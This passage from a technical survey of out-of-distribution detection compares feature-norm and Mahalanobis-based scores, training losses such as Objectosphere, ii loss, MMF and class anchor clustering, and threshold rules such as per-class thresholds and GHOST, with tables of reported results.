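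Kim and Yoon prove that known inputs have a higher variance than an unfamiliar input if the unfamiliar vector is nearly at right angles to every class mean. That condition fits far unfamiliar inputs better than near ones, which usually resemble some class. They also prove a stronger theorem without this condition, but there they assume that known inputs deviate from their class means only in directions that the class means span, which they call an idealised limit.

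Tests of the method used ImageNet as the known data, and the results are averages over a ResNet-50 and two transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B. All figures are percentages.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance alone | 59.9 | 88.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 80.2 | 62.9 |
| Mahalanobis with variance | 86.8 | 52.3 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 87.8 | 47.4 |
| MahaVar | 88.6 | 44.7 |

The variance term cut FPR95 by over 10 points without normalisation but by less than 3 points with it. The two corrections seem to fix many of the same errors, and normalisation fixes more of them.

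The gain also depended on the number of feature dimensions. For 1,000 class means to all be the same distance from each other, there must be at least 999 dimensions. ResNet-50 and Swin-B have more than that, and the variance term raised their AUROC by about 1.2 points. ViT-B has only 768, and its AUROC rose by 0.3 points.

Choosing MahaVar's weight, α, requires some unfamiliar images, unlike choosing β. Kim and Yoon chose α for the ImageNet networks using validation images from OpenImage-O, which also supplied one of the five test sets. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.1, and on ResNet-50 an α of 0.2 lowered the validation AUROC from 92.8% to 89.3%. They also tried a version that uses a ratio and has no weight to tune. Its FPR95 on ResNet-50 was 40.0%, slightly better than the tuned version's 41.3%.

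## Training the layer to push known and unknown classes apart

Correcting a score for feature size does not change the activation vectors. Cross-entropy training lengthens the vectors of known inputs but does not shorten those of unknown inputs, and it separates the classes without keeping each one close to its mean. A different loss can be designed to shorten the vectors of unknown inputs or to keep each class close to its mean. Which losses can be used depends mostly on whether the trainer has examples from outside the known classes.

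### With sample unknowns: a loss on the norm

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, noticed that a network trained on MNIST tended to produce shorter feature vectors for Devanagari characters than for digits, though the lengths overlapped a good deal. They tried to widen the gap by also training on background inputs, which belong to none of the known classes.

Dhamija and colleagues give background inputs no class and draw their feature vectors towards the origin. An unknown input can then share features with a known class as long as those features are weak. The usual approach is to add an "other" class, but they argue that this forces all background inputs into one region of feature space, even those that closely resemble a known class.

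Their loss has two parts. The first, the Entropic Open-Set loss, is ordinary cross-entropy for a known input. For a background input it is

J_E = −(1/C) Σₖ log pₖ

where C is the number of known classes. This is lowest when every class gets the same probability, 1/C. The zero vector achieves that if the output layer has no constants, because all the logits are then zero. But a long vector can achieve it too. If the weights for two classes are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the vector (0, 0, 9) gives both classes a logit of zero, and its norm is 9.

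The full loss, called Objectosphere, therefore adds a penalty on the norm itself:

J_R = J_E + λ × max(ξ − ‖z‖, 0)², for a known input

J_R = J_E + λ × ‖z‖², for a background input

Here ξ is the minimum norm for known inputs, and λ is the weight of the penalty. With ξ = 50, a known input with norm 60 adds no penalty. One with norm 40 adds 100λ, as much as a background input with norm 10. With this penalty, the zero vector is the only minimum for a background input.

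Dhamija and colleagues first tested this on a small network with only two features in its last hidden layer. The ten MNIST digits were the known classes and handwritten Latin letters were the background. These are the average norms of the test inputs, with standard deviations:

| Loss | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.9 ± 27.5 | 32.3 ± 18.5 |
| Entropic Open-Set | 50.1 ± 17.4 | 1.5 ± 2.5 |
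| Objectosphere | 76.8 ± 28.6 | 2.2 ± 4.7 |

Known vectors were about 3 times as long as unknown ones with cross-entropy, 33 times with the entropic loss and 35 times with Objectosphere. Nearly all of the increase here therefore came from equalising the probabilities, even though this does not act on the norm directly. Objectosphere's extra penalty mainly kept the known vectors long, and also increased their spread.

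The next table gives the correct classification rate in per cent when the threshold on the top softmax probability accepts 1% of the unknown inputs. The first three rows are for the digit network. The last two are for a ResNet-18 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with half of the broad categories of CIFAR-100 as background. The other half supplied the unknown images in the last row.

| Unknown inputs | Cross-entropy | "Other" class | Entropic | Objectosphere |
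|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari characters | 7.8 | 75.3 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
| Typeface letters | 49.5 | 90.7 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 92.9 | 97.3 | 98.0 | 97.9 |
| SVHN house numbers | 46.0 | 48.0 | 42.8 | 50.7 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen half | 23.4 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 36.0 |

An "other" class with well-chosen examples is therefore much better than none, and on the photographs it did almost as well as Objectosphere when the score was the top probability alone. But multiplying the top probability by the norm, ‖z‖, raised Objectosphere's rate from 50.7% to 54.5% on the house numbers and from 36.0% to 43.3% on the unseen half of CIFAR-100. It didn't help in the digit network, which has two features.

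The choice of background matters a great deal. Training the digit network with letters as background also protected it against CIFAR photographs, but training it with CIFAR photographs did not protect it against letters. Letters share strokes with digits, so the network has to learn finer distinctions to keep them near the origin. The last row of the table is an easier test because the background and the unknown images came from the same dataset. The house numbers came from a different dataset, and on them the entropic loss did worse than plain cross-entropy.

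Objectosphere also requires choosing two settings. A larger ξ lengthens all the vectors, including the unknown ones, so the useful value is the one that best separates known from unknown vectors. Dhamija and colleagues suggest training with half of the background classes and testing on the other half, which adds to the work.

### Without sample unknowns: the ii loss

A trainer who has only the known classes can't shrink the vectors of anything else. It is still possible to tighten each class and move the class means apart, in the hope that unknown inputs land in the space between them. Hassen (2018), in *Learning a Neural-network-based Representation for Open Set Recognition*, does this with the ii loss, named after its two parts, the intra-class spread and the inter-class separation:

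spread = (1/N) Σ ‖z − μ_y‖², summed over the N training inputs

separation = min ‖μₘ − μₙ‖², over all pairs of different classes

ii loss = spread − separation

The separation depends only on the closest pair of class means. An average over all pairs could be large even if two classes nearly coincided, as long as others were far apart.

By itself, this loss can be lowered just by scaling up every vector. If the spread is 1 and the closest means are 3 apart, the loss is 1 − 9 = −8. Doubling every vector lowers it to 4 − 36 = −32, but the order of the outlier scores doesn't change. Hassen found batch normalisation extremely important for this reason. It fixes the mean and variance of each feature, which stops the layer's outputs from growing. Without it in the last layer, the separation kept increasing for as long as training went on.

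At test time, the outlier score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, which the loss also reduces for known inputs. Hassen's main criticism of OpenMax is that it lacks this match between training and testing. Cross-entropy does not directly pull the inputs of a class toward their mean.

Hassen compared the two losses on six known classes from each of three datasets, with 30 runs per dataset. The outlier score for both losses was the distance to the nearest class mean.

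| Dataset | AUROC, cross-entropy | AUROC, ii loss |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.928 | 0.959 |
| Microsoft malware | 0.914 | 0.939 |
| Android malware | 0.776 | 0.856 |

Training with the ii loss alone slightly reduced ordinary accuracy. On all ten digits, with nothing to reject, accuracy fell from 99.42% to 99.31%. On the Android samples it fell from 93.10% to 92.68%, a difference that could be due to chance. Training with both losses at once brought accuracy on the digits back up to 99.40%, but the AUROC with six known digits was 0.948, lower than with the ii loss alone.

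### Enlarging the largest features

Jia and Chan start from individual features. They had found that the largest features of a known class mean contribute most to its distance from the mean of the unknown inputs. MMF, short for "min max feature", is an extra term in the loss that enlarges these features and shrinks the smallest ones. For each class i it takes two numbers from the class mean:

maxᵢ = the largest magnitude among the features of μᵢ

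minᵢ = the smallest magnitude among the features of μᵢ

The term is then the largest of the minima, minus the smallest of the maxima:

MMF = maxᵢ(minᵢ) − minᵢ(maxᵢ)

In Jia and Chan's digit network, the six class means give these numbers:

| Digit | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest magnitude | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Smallest magnitude | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

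The smallest of the classes' largest magnitudes is 1.2, and the largest of their smallest magnitudes is 0.45, so MMF = 0.45 − 1.2 = −0.75. Training lowers this value by raising the 1.2 and reducing the 0.45. Both numbers belong to the digit 2, so at this point MMF acts on that class alone. Once another class has the lowest largest magnitude, training raises that one instead. Jia and Chan also tried averages over all the classes, which worked less well.

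When the loss acts on the features directly, as the ii loss does, training minimises the sum of that loss and λ × MMF. With cross-entropy, each training step updates the weights first to reduce MMF and then again to reduce cross-entropy. The two updates nearly double the training time, whereas adding MMF to the ii loss lengthens training by about 1%.

### Why the unknown mean moves too

Jia and Chan also shrank the smallest features because enlarging only the top features moved the unknown mean away from the origin as well. Norms calculated from their printed class means show that the full MMF limits this drift but doesn't undo it. The unknown mean had a norm of about 0.2 with plain cross-entropy, 2.0 when training enlarged only the top features, and 0.9 with the full MMF. On the Microsoft malware data, the corresponding norms were 0.8, 4.5 and 2.0.

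The likely reason is that the unknown mean stays close to the average of the known means. The unknown class mixes four digits that share strokes with different known digits, so its mean is a blend. With plain cross-entropy, positive and negative values nearly cancel in each feature, and both averages are near the origin. When only the top features were enlarged, the values no longer cancelled as well. The digits 6 and 9 both had large negative values in the fourth feature (−2.6 and −2.5), while the other four were around −0.5. The known average in that feature was about −1.2, and the unknown mean was −1.4. With the full MMF, each digit had its largest value in a different feature, so no feature was large for more than one class and the average moved less.

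Jia and Chan report that MMF increased the distance between the mean of the digit 9 and the unknown mean from 2.32 to 2.62. The other digits didn't all follow. These are the distances from each known mean to the unknown mean, calculated from the printed values:

| Training | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
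| Top features only | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Full MMF | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

Batch normalisation is probably why the average is the same in all three networks. It keeps the variance of each feature across the six class means close to 1. With six features, the class means are then typically √6, or about 2.4, from their own centre, and the unknown mean lies near that centre. Enlarging one feature of a class therefore has to reduce something else.

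So whatever MMF improves, at least in this network, it isn't the average distance between known and unknown means. It may tighten the classes, or move individual unknown inputs in ways that the mean conceals. Histograms from a network trained with another loss, the triplet loss, fit the second possibility, because adding MMF raised the outlier scores of the unknown digits. (The triplet loss makes each input lie closer to an example of its own class than to an example of another class, by a set margin.)

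### How much MMF helps

Jia and Chan added MMF to cross-entropy, the ii loss and the triplet loss on four datasets. They used three random choices of known classes per dataset and ten runs for each choice, so every figure is an average of 30 runs. These are the AUROCs for the first two losses:

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | with MMF | with top features only | ii loss | with MMF | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
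| MNIST | 0.9255 | 0.9479 | 0.9515 | 0.9578 | 0.9649 | 0.9138 |
| CIFAR-10 in greyscale | 0.5803 | 0.5982 | 0.6103 | 0.6392 | 0.6419 | 0.6757 |
| Microsoft malware | 0.9148 | 0.9500 | 0.9387 | 0.9385 | 0.9461 | 0.8739 |
| Android malware | 0.7506 | 0.8205 | 0.8152 | 0.8427 | 0.8694 | 0.4150 |

MMF raised the AUROC for every loss on every dataset. Jia and Chan also measured the area under the curve only up to a false positive rate of 10%. This restricted area matters more for malware, where false alarms are harmful. Across both measures, the improvement was statistically significant in 16 of 24 comparisons. However, with cross-entropy on MNIST, the restricted area fell slightly, from 0.0765 to 0.0744 out of a possible 0.1.

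The trained variants did poorly on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where OpenMax outperformed all of them. Even with MMF, cross-entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.5982, not far above guessing. Adding MMF to cross-entropy lowered the F1 score for the unknown class from 0.370 to 0.327, compared with 0.541 for OpenMax. On the Android malware, that F1 score rose, but only from 0.003 to 0.114.

Enlarging the top features without shrinking the smallest ones gave a higher AUROC than the full MMF in four of the twelve combinations of loss and dataset, including cross-entropy on both image datasets. The case for shrinking the smallest features is therefore weaker than its motivation suggests. The ii loss alone also beat cross-entropy with MMF on every dataset except the Microsoft malware dataset, so when the main loss can be chosen freely, that choice matters more than whether to add MMF.

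### Fixing the class centres in advance

In the ii loss and in MMF, the class means move as the network learns. *Class Anchor Clustering*, by Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, instead fixes a centre for each class before training, then trains the network to bring each input's logits close to the centre of its class. With three classes, the centres are (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10), so every pair of centres is 14.1 apart.

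If dₖ is the distance from an input's logits to the centre of class k, and y is the correct class, the loss is

L = log(1 + Σₖ exp(d_y − dₖ)) + λ d_y, where the sum leaves out class y

The first term is small when the correct centre is much nearer than the others. The second depends only on the distance to the correct centre. An input of class 1 with logits (8, 1, 0) is 2.2 from its own centre and at least 12 from the other two. The first term is then below 0.0001 and has almost no effect on further training. With the λ of 0.1 that Miller and colleagues used, the second term is still 0.22, so training still moves the input's logits towards the correct centre. On CIFAR-10, with six known classes and four unknown ones, the two terms together gave an AUROC of 0.803, compared with 0.739 for a version of the first term alone and 0.751 for the second alone.

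After training, the method replaces each fixed centre with the mean of the training inputs that the network classified correctly. The outlier score is the smallest value of

γₖ = dₖ × (1 − qₖ)

where q is the softmax of the negative distances, so that the nearest class has the highest qₖ. A low score requires an input to be near one centre and much nearer to it than to the others.

This product can give a long logit vector a lower outlier score than one much closer to a centre. With the centres above, an input with logits (20, 0, 0) is 10 from the nearest centre, more than four times as far as the input at (8, 1, 0). But it scores lower, about 0.0001 against 0.0002, because its q₁ is even closer to 1. The plain distance to the nearest centre would rank the two correctly. Such inputs may be rare in practice, but the score doesn't keep accepted inputs as close to the centres as its description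 suggests.

The results on photographs are much better than MMF's, though the networks and image colour also differ. Miller and colleagues report an AUROC of 80.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 69.5% for OpenMax. On Tiny ImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, they report 76.0%, compared with 57.6% for OpenMax. Accuracy on the known classes was about the same as with cross-entropy.

Miller and colleagues also measured how much the distances of known and unknown inputs overlap, on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. Their loss reduced the overlap from 0.41 to 0.32 on MNIST, from 0.95 to 0.87 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.98 to 0.91 on Tiny ImageNet. Training for tight classes therefore helps, but most of the overlap remains.

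### Can the classes be too tight?

CenterLoss, an older method from face recognition with the same aim, adds a penalty to cross-entropy for the distance between each input and a learned centre for its class. Miller and colleagues found that it did nearly as well as their own loss when they fixed the centres, with an AUROC of 0.786 on CIFAR-10 and 0.765 on Tiny ImageNet. With learned centres, its AUROC dropped to 0.763 and 0.738. They suggest that varied photographs give a noisy signal about where a class centre should be.

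Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, reports that CenterLoss harms detection. The system in question is a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and it works as follows:

1. Combine features from an early and a late layer of the network.
2. Divide the resulting vector by its norm and compute the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean.
3. Feed this distance into a small second network, together with the highest cosine similarity to a class mean and the entropy of the softmax probabilities.
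4. Use the second network's output as the outlier score.

The second network learned from CIFAR-10 images, random noise and 5,000 of the SVHN house numbers. Ray then trained the whole system with and without CenterLoss. These are the AUROCs:

| Unfamiliar inputs | With CenterLoss | Without |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, other images | 0.9163 | 0.9372 |
| 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | 0.8955 | 0.9079 |
| Random noise | 0.9980 | 1.0000 |
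| Average | 0.9366 | 0.9483 |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was slightly higher with CenterLoss, at 93.4% against 93.1%. Ray concludes that features arranged for classification are not the best for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

The evidence for this is weak because the comparison uses a single run of each version. Ray repeated only the version with CenterLoss, using five random starting points. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.9209 to 0.9448, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. If the other version varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.012, almost exactly the difference in the table, so the result could easily be chance.

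The two proposed causes are also untested. The first is that CenterLoss squeezes the space between the classes, where unfamiliar inputs would otherwise stand out. But by Ray's own measure, the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them rose from 2.5 to 7.5, so the classes moved further apart relative to their size. The second is that very tight classes make the covariance matrix unreliable because a few directions dominate it. This is plausible for a Mahalanobis score, which divides by the variance in each direction. If this is right, the harm should be smaller for plain Euclidean distance.

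Tight classes could also do harm in another way. A network that has to map every dog to the same point must learn to ignore the details that distinguish one dog from another, and some of those details might have distinguished a fox from a dog.

The two findings on CenterLoss don't really contradict each other. Miller and colleagues scored inputs by their distance to a centre, using the same scale in every direction, which works best if every class is equally compact. The Mahalanobis distance already corrects for the spread within classes, so training that reduces this spread helps it less.

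### Training on direction alone

The losses so far all act on the positions of the vectors. Haas and colleagues (2023) instead remove the norm from the training loss by normalising the features, so that the output layer receives z/‖z‖ in place of z. At test time they use the norm of the unnormalised z to decide whether to reject an input.

Doubling z leaves z/‖z‖ and therefore the loss unchanged, so the network can no longer lower its loss by lengthening vectors, which was the explanation for long vectors in ordinary networks. Any remaining difference in length has to come from how strongly an input activates the features the network has learned. This is a reason to expect the norm to reflect familiarity more cleanly, but the loss doesn't guarantee it. The contrastive ResNet-50 that Park and colleagues tested probably also learned from directions alone, and its plain norm was close to useless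 on ImageNet.

Ray cites a 2022 paper by Haas, Yolland and Rabus as showing that normalising the features makes neural collapse happen earlier in training and improves detection. This counts against a general rule of avoiding tight classes, since neural collapse is the extreme case of tight classes. Mahalanobis++ also divides the features by their norm, but only after training, and then discards the norm.

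LogitNorm is a related method that divides the logits by their own norm. Its loss for an input of class y is

−log [exp(ℓ_y / (τ‖ℓ‖)) / Σₖ exp(ℓₖ / (τ‖ℓ‖))]

where τ is a constant. The purpose is to stop the network from becoming more confident merely by making its logits larger. Since the logits are a weighted sum of the features, their norm is roughly proportional to ‖z‖, and the effect resembles dividing by the feature norm.

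*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* describes two side effects of LogitNorm that don't necessarily occur when a network normalises its features instead. One is dimensional collapse, in which the features vary almost entirely along a few directions. A distance score then loses information, because an unfamiliar input can't stand out along directions in which the features barely vary. The other is origin collapse, in which the features of unfamiliar inputs gather near the origin. The paper finds some of this with plain cross-entropy too, and argues that LogitNorm encourages it.

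Whether origin collapse is a fault depends on the score. Objectosphere is designed to produce it, and thresholding the norm relies on it. A cluster at the origin is less useful for a score based on which side of a boundary an input lies on, or how far it is from that boundary.

Extended LogitNorm replaces the norm with the average distance from the input to the boundaries between its predicted class and the others. If k is the predicted class, that average is

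D(z) = (1/(C − 1)) Σᵢ |ℓₖ − ℓᵢ| / ‖wₖ − wᵢ‖, summed over the other classes

and the loss is the cross-entropy of the logits divided by D(z). Suppose the logits are (6, 2, 1) and the weights of class 1 differ from those of each other class by a vector of length 2. The boundaries are 2 and 2.5 away, so D is 2.25 and the loss uses the logits (2.67, 0.89, 0.44). Without constants in the output layer, doubling z doubles both the logits and D, so length still brings no advantage.

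The divisor D is zero wherever all the classes are tied, whereas the norm is zero only at the origin. For a network with 512 features and ten classes, these ties form a space of 503 dimensions. The paper argues that this larger set of zeros keeps the features from collapsing to a single point. In its measurements on CIFAR-10, the variation of the features was spread more evenly across directions than with LogitNorm.

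For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the new loss improved all six outlier scores in the paper's comparison. With the top softmax probability as the score, the average FPR95 fell from 48.2% to 26.5% on near unfamiliar images and from 31.7% to 13.7% on far ones. The distance to the nearest training inputs, which is the most similar of the six to class-mean distance, started with a lower FPR95 and improved less, from 34.0% to 28.1% on near images and from 24.3% to 15.2% on far ones.

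On ImageNet the gain is mostly on far images. These are AUROCs in per cent for a ResNet-50, with the top softmax probability as the score. NINCO and SSB-hard are the two near sets:

| Loss | SSB-hard | NINCO | Far average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.1 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| LogitNorm | 67.5 | 81.7 | 91.5 |
| Extended LogitNorm | 70.5 | 83.2 | 93.2 |

On SSB-hard, the hardest set, plain cross-entropy was still the best of the three.

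### Choosing a loss

The most useful comparison for this choice sets Objectosphere against class anchor clustering, because one has sample unknowns and the other doesn't. Miller and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and compared their correct classification rates, in per cent, with the published ones for Objectosphere:

| Unknown images | Unknown images accepted | Objectosphere | Class anchor clustering |
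|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, unseen part | 1% | 43.3 | 32.5 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen part | 10% | 66.5 | 73.8 |
| SVHN | 1% | 54.5 | 68.3 |
| SVHN | 10% | 70.1 | 82.6 |

Objectosphere performs better only when its background images came from the same dataset as the unknown ones and the threshold has to be very strict. Some real applications meet these conditions, such as a malware classifier whose operator has collected harmless programs and examples of malware families too small to learn. There is little reason to prefer Objectosphere when the background examples don't resemble the unknown inputs that will arrive later.

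When no such examples are available, it is better to train the distance that will be used as the score. The evidence on malware and digits supports the ii loss, which needs no settings of its own beyond batch normalisation. For photographs, or for more than a handful of classes, fixed centres have stronger results. As Miller and colleagues raised the number of known classes from 10 to 50, detection declined faster with learned centres than with fixed ones. Fixed centres also needed about half as many passes through the training data.

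MMF makes the most sense when combined with the ii loss, where it adds almost no overhead and gave small gains on all four datasets. Combining it with cross-entropy is harder to justify, since the ii loss alone usually performed better in about half the training time.

The case for tightening the classes is weaker if the score will be a Mahalanobis distance, so it is worth training both with and without the penalty, from several starting points each. Extended LogitNorm suits a trainer who hasn't chosen a score, because it improved several different kinds and has no setting to tune. Its ImageNet results came from training an already trained ResNet-50 for 30 more rounds, so it can be applied to an existing classifier.

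## Setting the threshold and testing the rejector

People setting the threshold for an outlier score usually have plenty of known inputs but none of the unfamiliar ones that will arrive later. They therefore usually choose a threshold that accepts roughly a fixed share of known inputs. Measuring how many unfamiliar inputs it also accepts requires a separate test.

### Three threshold rules

Jia and Chan used the 99th-percentile rule with MMF. The rule sets the threshold at the outlier score that 99% of the training inputs don't exceed, so it requires only the training data.

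The three-standard-deviation rule first scales the distances separately for each class. It comes from Jia and Chan (2022), *Representation Learning with Function Call Graph Transformations for Malware Open Set Recognition*, which uses networks to recognise malware families from records of which functions in a program call which others.

1. For each class k, compute the average mₖ and the standard deviation sₖ of the distances from its training inputs to the class mean.
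2. For a new input, measure the distance dₖ to every class mean and compute |dₖ − mₖ| / sₖ.
3. Use the smallest of these values as the outlier score.
4. Reject the input if the score is above 3. Otherwise, give it the label of the class with the smallest value.

The 3 comes from the normal distribution, in which about 99.7% of values lie within three standard deviations of the average. Suppose the training distances average 2 for class A, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 6 for class B, with a standard deviation of 1. The rejector then accepts distances up to 3.5 for class A and up to 9 for class B.

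Because of the absolute value, the rule also rejects inputs that are unusually close to a class mean. An input exactly on the mean of A is four standard deviations from the typical distance, so A doesn't accept it. This can be useful in a layer with many features, where almost no known input lies near its class mean but a vector of zeros might. Jia and Chan's layer had only six features, so the absolute value probably made little difference.

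On two malware datasets, Jia and Chan found that this rule gave F1 scores similar to those of the 99th-percentile rule.

The held-out rule uses known inputs that the network has never seen:

1. Set aside some inputs of the known classes before training.
2. Train the network and compute the class means, and any covariance matrix, without them.
3. Compute the outlier scores of the held-out inputs.
4. Set the threshold at the value that 95% of these scores don't exceed.

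### Why training scores make the threshold too tight

An overfitted network has learned accidental details of its training inputs, and it places those inputs closer to their class means than new inputs of the same classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that the extreme clustering of neural collapse often appears in the training data but not in the test data. Suppose 99% of the training inputs lie within a distance of 3 from their class mean, but only 90% of new known inputs do. A threshold of 3, chosen to reject 1% of known inputs, then rejects 10% of the new ones. AUROC doesn't show this error because it doesn't use a threshold.

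The class means overfit as well, since each training input pulls the mean of its class towards itself. In a class with N training inputs, the average squared distance from the mean is 1 − 1/N times the true variance of the class for those inputs and 1 + 1/N times the true variance for new ones. The difference hardly matters with a thousand inputs, but for a malware family with ten samples the factors are 0.9 and 1.1.

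The effect can be much larger for a Mahalanobis score, because the covariance matrix has so many entries to estimate. The squared distances of the training inputs always average d, the number of features. If the classes are Gaussian, those of new known inputs average about

d × N / (N − d)

where N is now the total number of training inputs. With 1,024 features and 10,000 training inputs, this is about 1,141. A threshold that accepts 95% of the training inputs would be about 1,095, so it would reject roughly four in five new known inputs. With over a million training inputs, as in ImageNet, the average rises by less than 1.

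Held-out inputs avoid all three problems, though a small held-out set gives an imprecise threshold. The share of new inputs from known classes that the system accepts typically differs from 95% by about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 held-out inputs, and by about 3 points with 50.

### One threshold for unequal classes

A threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs overall can accept a much smaller share of some classes. If ten classes are equally common, the system could accept 99% of inputs from nine of them and only 59% from the tenth. When one class is much larger than the others, it largely determines the threshold.

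This happened in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (Graf, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which used microscope images of mouse liver to look for side effects of drugs. The system labels each pixel as healthy tissue or as a known type of lesion, such as inflammation or necrosis, and should flag everything else as unknown. The unknown test cases were apoptosis (the death of single cells) and faults in staining or processing.

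The outlier score is the Mahalanobis distance from a pixel's normalised features to the mean of its predicted class. A threshold that accepted 99% of all pixels worked well for healthy tissue but rejected many pixels of known lesions, because the lesion pixels' scores were distributed quite differently.

Graf and colleagues therefore set a threshold for each class:

1. Group the training and validation pixels by predicted class.
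2. In each group, set the threshold that accepts a fixed share p of the pixels.
3. Compare each new pixel with the threshold of its predicted class.

They tried values of p from 95% upwards. Among those that labelled at most 0.25% of lesion pixels as healthy on the validation images, they chose the one with the fewest false alarms. The table gives the results on the test images, in per cent.

| Error | One threshold | Class thresholds |
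|---|---|---|
| Known lesion flagged as unknown | 28.08 | 3.64 |
| Unknown case labelled as a known lesion | 0.69 | 10.51 |
| Lesion or other anomaly labelled healthy | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Healthy tissue labelled abnormal | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Class thresholds greatly reduced one type of error and increased another. If the two are equally bad, class thresholds are better unless unknown cases are more than about 2.5 times as common as known lesions, and Graf and colleagues expect known lesions to be more common. The error that matters most to them, missing a lesion altogether, hardly changed.

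The selected p was 98.6% for the single threshold and 99.6% for the class thresholds, so part of the change comes from accepting more pixels overall.

The class thresholds should have rejected about 0.4% of the pixels in each predicted class, but they rejected 3.64% of the known lesion pixels. This may be because the thresholds came partly from training pixels, or because the test images looked different from those used to set the thresholds.

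A separate threshold for each class also requires enough scores from that class. With p at 99.6%, a class needs at least 250 scores for one to lie beyond the threshold.

### GHOST

Dividing each class's score by its own threshold, and then rejecting anything above 1, gives the same decisions as class-specific thresholds. So it is also possible to correct the scores class by class and keep a single threshold. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, do this with a separate Gaussian for every feature in every class:

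1. For each class k, compute the mean μₖᵢ and the standard deviation σₖᵢ of every feature i over the training inputs that the network classifies correctly.
2. For a new input, find the class k with the highest logit ℓₖ.
3. Add up how many standard deviations each feature is from its mean: s = Σᵢ |zᵢ − μₖᵢ| / σₖᵢ.
4. Compute γ = ℓₖ / s, and reject the input if γ is below the threshold.

Here a high value means that the input is familiar. The correction applies to vectors that are longer than expected as well as to those that are shorter. In a toy class with three features, the means are (7, 1, 1), the standard deviations are (1, 0.5, 0.5), and the logit equals the first feature:

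| Input | Activation vector | Logit | s | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | (6, 1.5, 1) | 6 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Too long | (14, 2, 2) | 14 | 11 | 1.3 |
| Too short | (3.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 3.5 | 5.5 | 0.6 |

The maximum logit would rank the overlong vector as the most familiar of the three, whereas γ ranks the typical one first. γ's ranking is useful in networks where unfamiliar photographs have longer vectors than known ones.

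Lengthening the vector further in the same direction lowers γ only towards 0.64, because the logit and s grow together. A threshold below 0.64 would accept such vectors at any length. Rabinowitz and colleagues base GHOST on Bendale and Boult's theory, which requires the score to fall with distance from the class mean. In this example, rejecting the longer vectors also requires a threshold above 0.64.

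GHOST's only setting is the threshold. It is also less sensitive to mislabelled training images than OpenMax, whose Weibull fit uses only the most distant members of each class. But it treats the features as unrelated, so it can't recognise an unusual combination of individually ordinary values.

A statistical test rejected the Gaussian assumption for about 3% of the feature distributions in each of the two main networks, and for 8% in an older one, DenseNet-121. The test covers one feature at a time, so its results don't contradict Müller and Hein's finding that the norms of whole vectors vary more than they would under a joint Gaussian.

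To compare classes, Rabinowitz and colleagues set the threshold to accept 10% of the unfamiliar images and computed the correct classification rate of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They then divided the standard deviation of these rates by their average. A lower result means that the system treats the classes more equally. These are the figures for a large vision transformer called MAE-H, with FPR95 in per cent:

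| Unfamiliar images | FPR95, GHOST | FPR95, top probability | Variation, GHOST | Variation, top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-easy | 58 | 65 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| SSB-hard | 62 | 75 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| NINCO | 47 | 65 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| OpenImage-O | 26 | 52 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Some of the drop in variation comes from dividing by a higher average, but a comparison without this division also favours GHOST. As the threshold became stricter, GHOST's correct classification rate fell about equally for the network's easiest and hardest classes, whereas with the top softmax probability, the rate fell much faster for the hardest classes.

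The main comparison doesn't include a Mahalanobis score, so it doesn't show whether GHOST is better than Mahalanobis++.

### What the threshold does in use

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are unfamiliar. Its threshold accepts 95% of known inputs, and its FPR95 is 21%.

| | Total | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 9,900 | 9,405 | 495 |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 21 | 79 |

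The system rejects 574 inputs, but only 79 of them are unfamiliar, and it accepts another 21 unfamiliar inputs. About six in seven rejections are therefore false alarms, even though an FPR95 of 21% is better than most of the figures above for photographs.

A better score would barely help, because the 95% threshold causes most of the false alarms. Even if the system rejected all 100 unfamiliar inputs, it would still reject the 495 known ones, so only 17% of its rejections would be right.

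Accepting 99% of known inputs would reduce the false alarms to 99. If half of the unfamiliar inputs then passed, 50 of the 149 rejections, or about a third, would be correct. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious it is to miss an unfamiliar input and how many rejections people have time to check.

The mix of inputs matters just as much. If 10% of the 10,000 inputs were unfamiliar, the original threshold would reject 450 known inputs and 790 unfamiliar ones, so 64% of the rejections would be correct. AUROC and FPR95 would be the same in both cases, so calculating the share of false alarms also requires an estimate of how common unfamiliar inputs are.

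### The open-set classification rate curve

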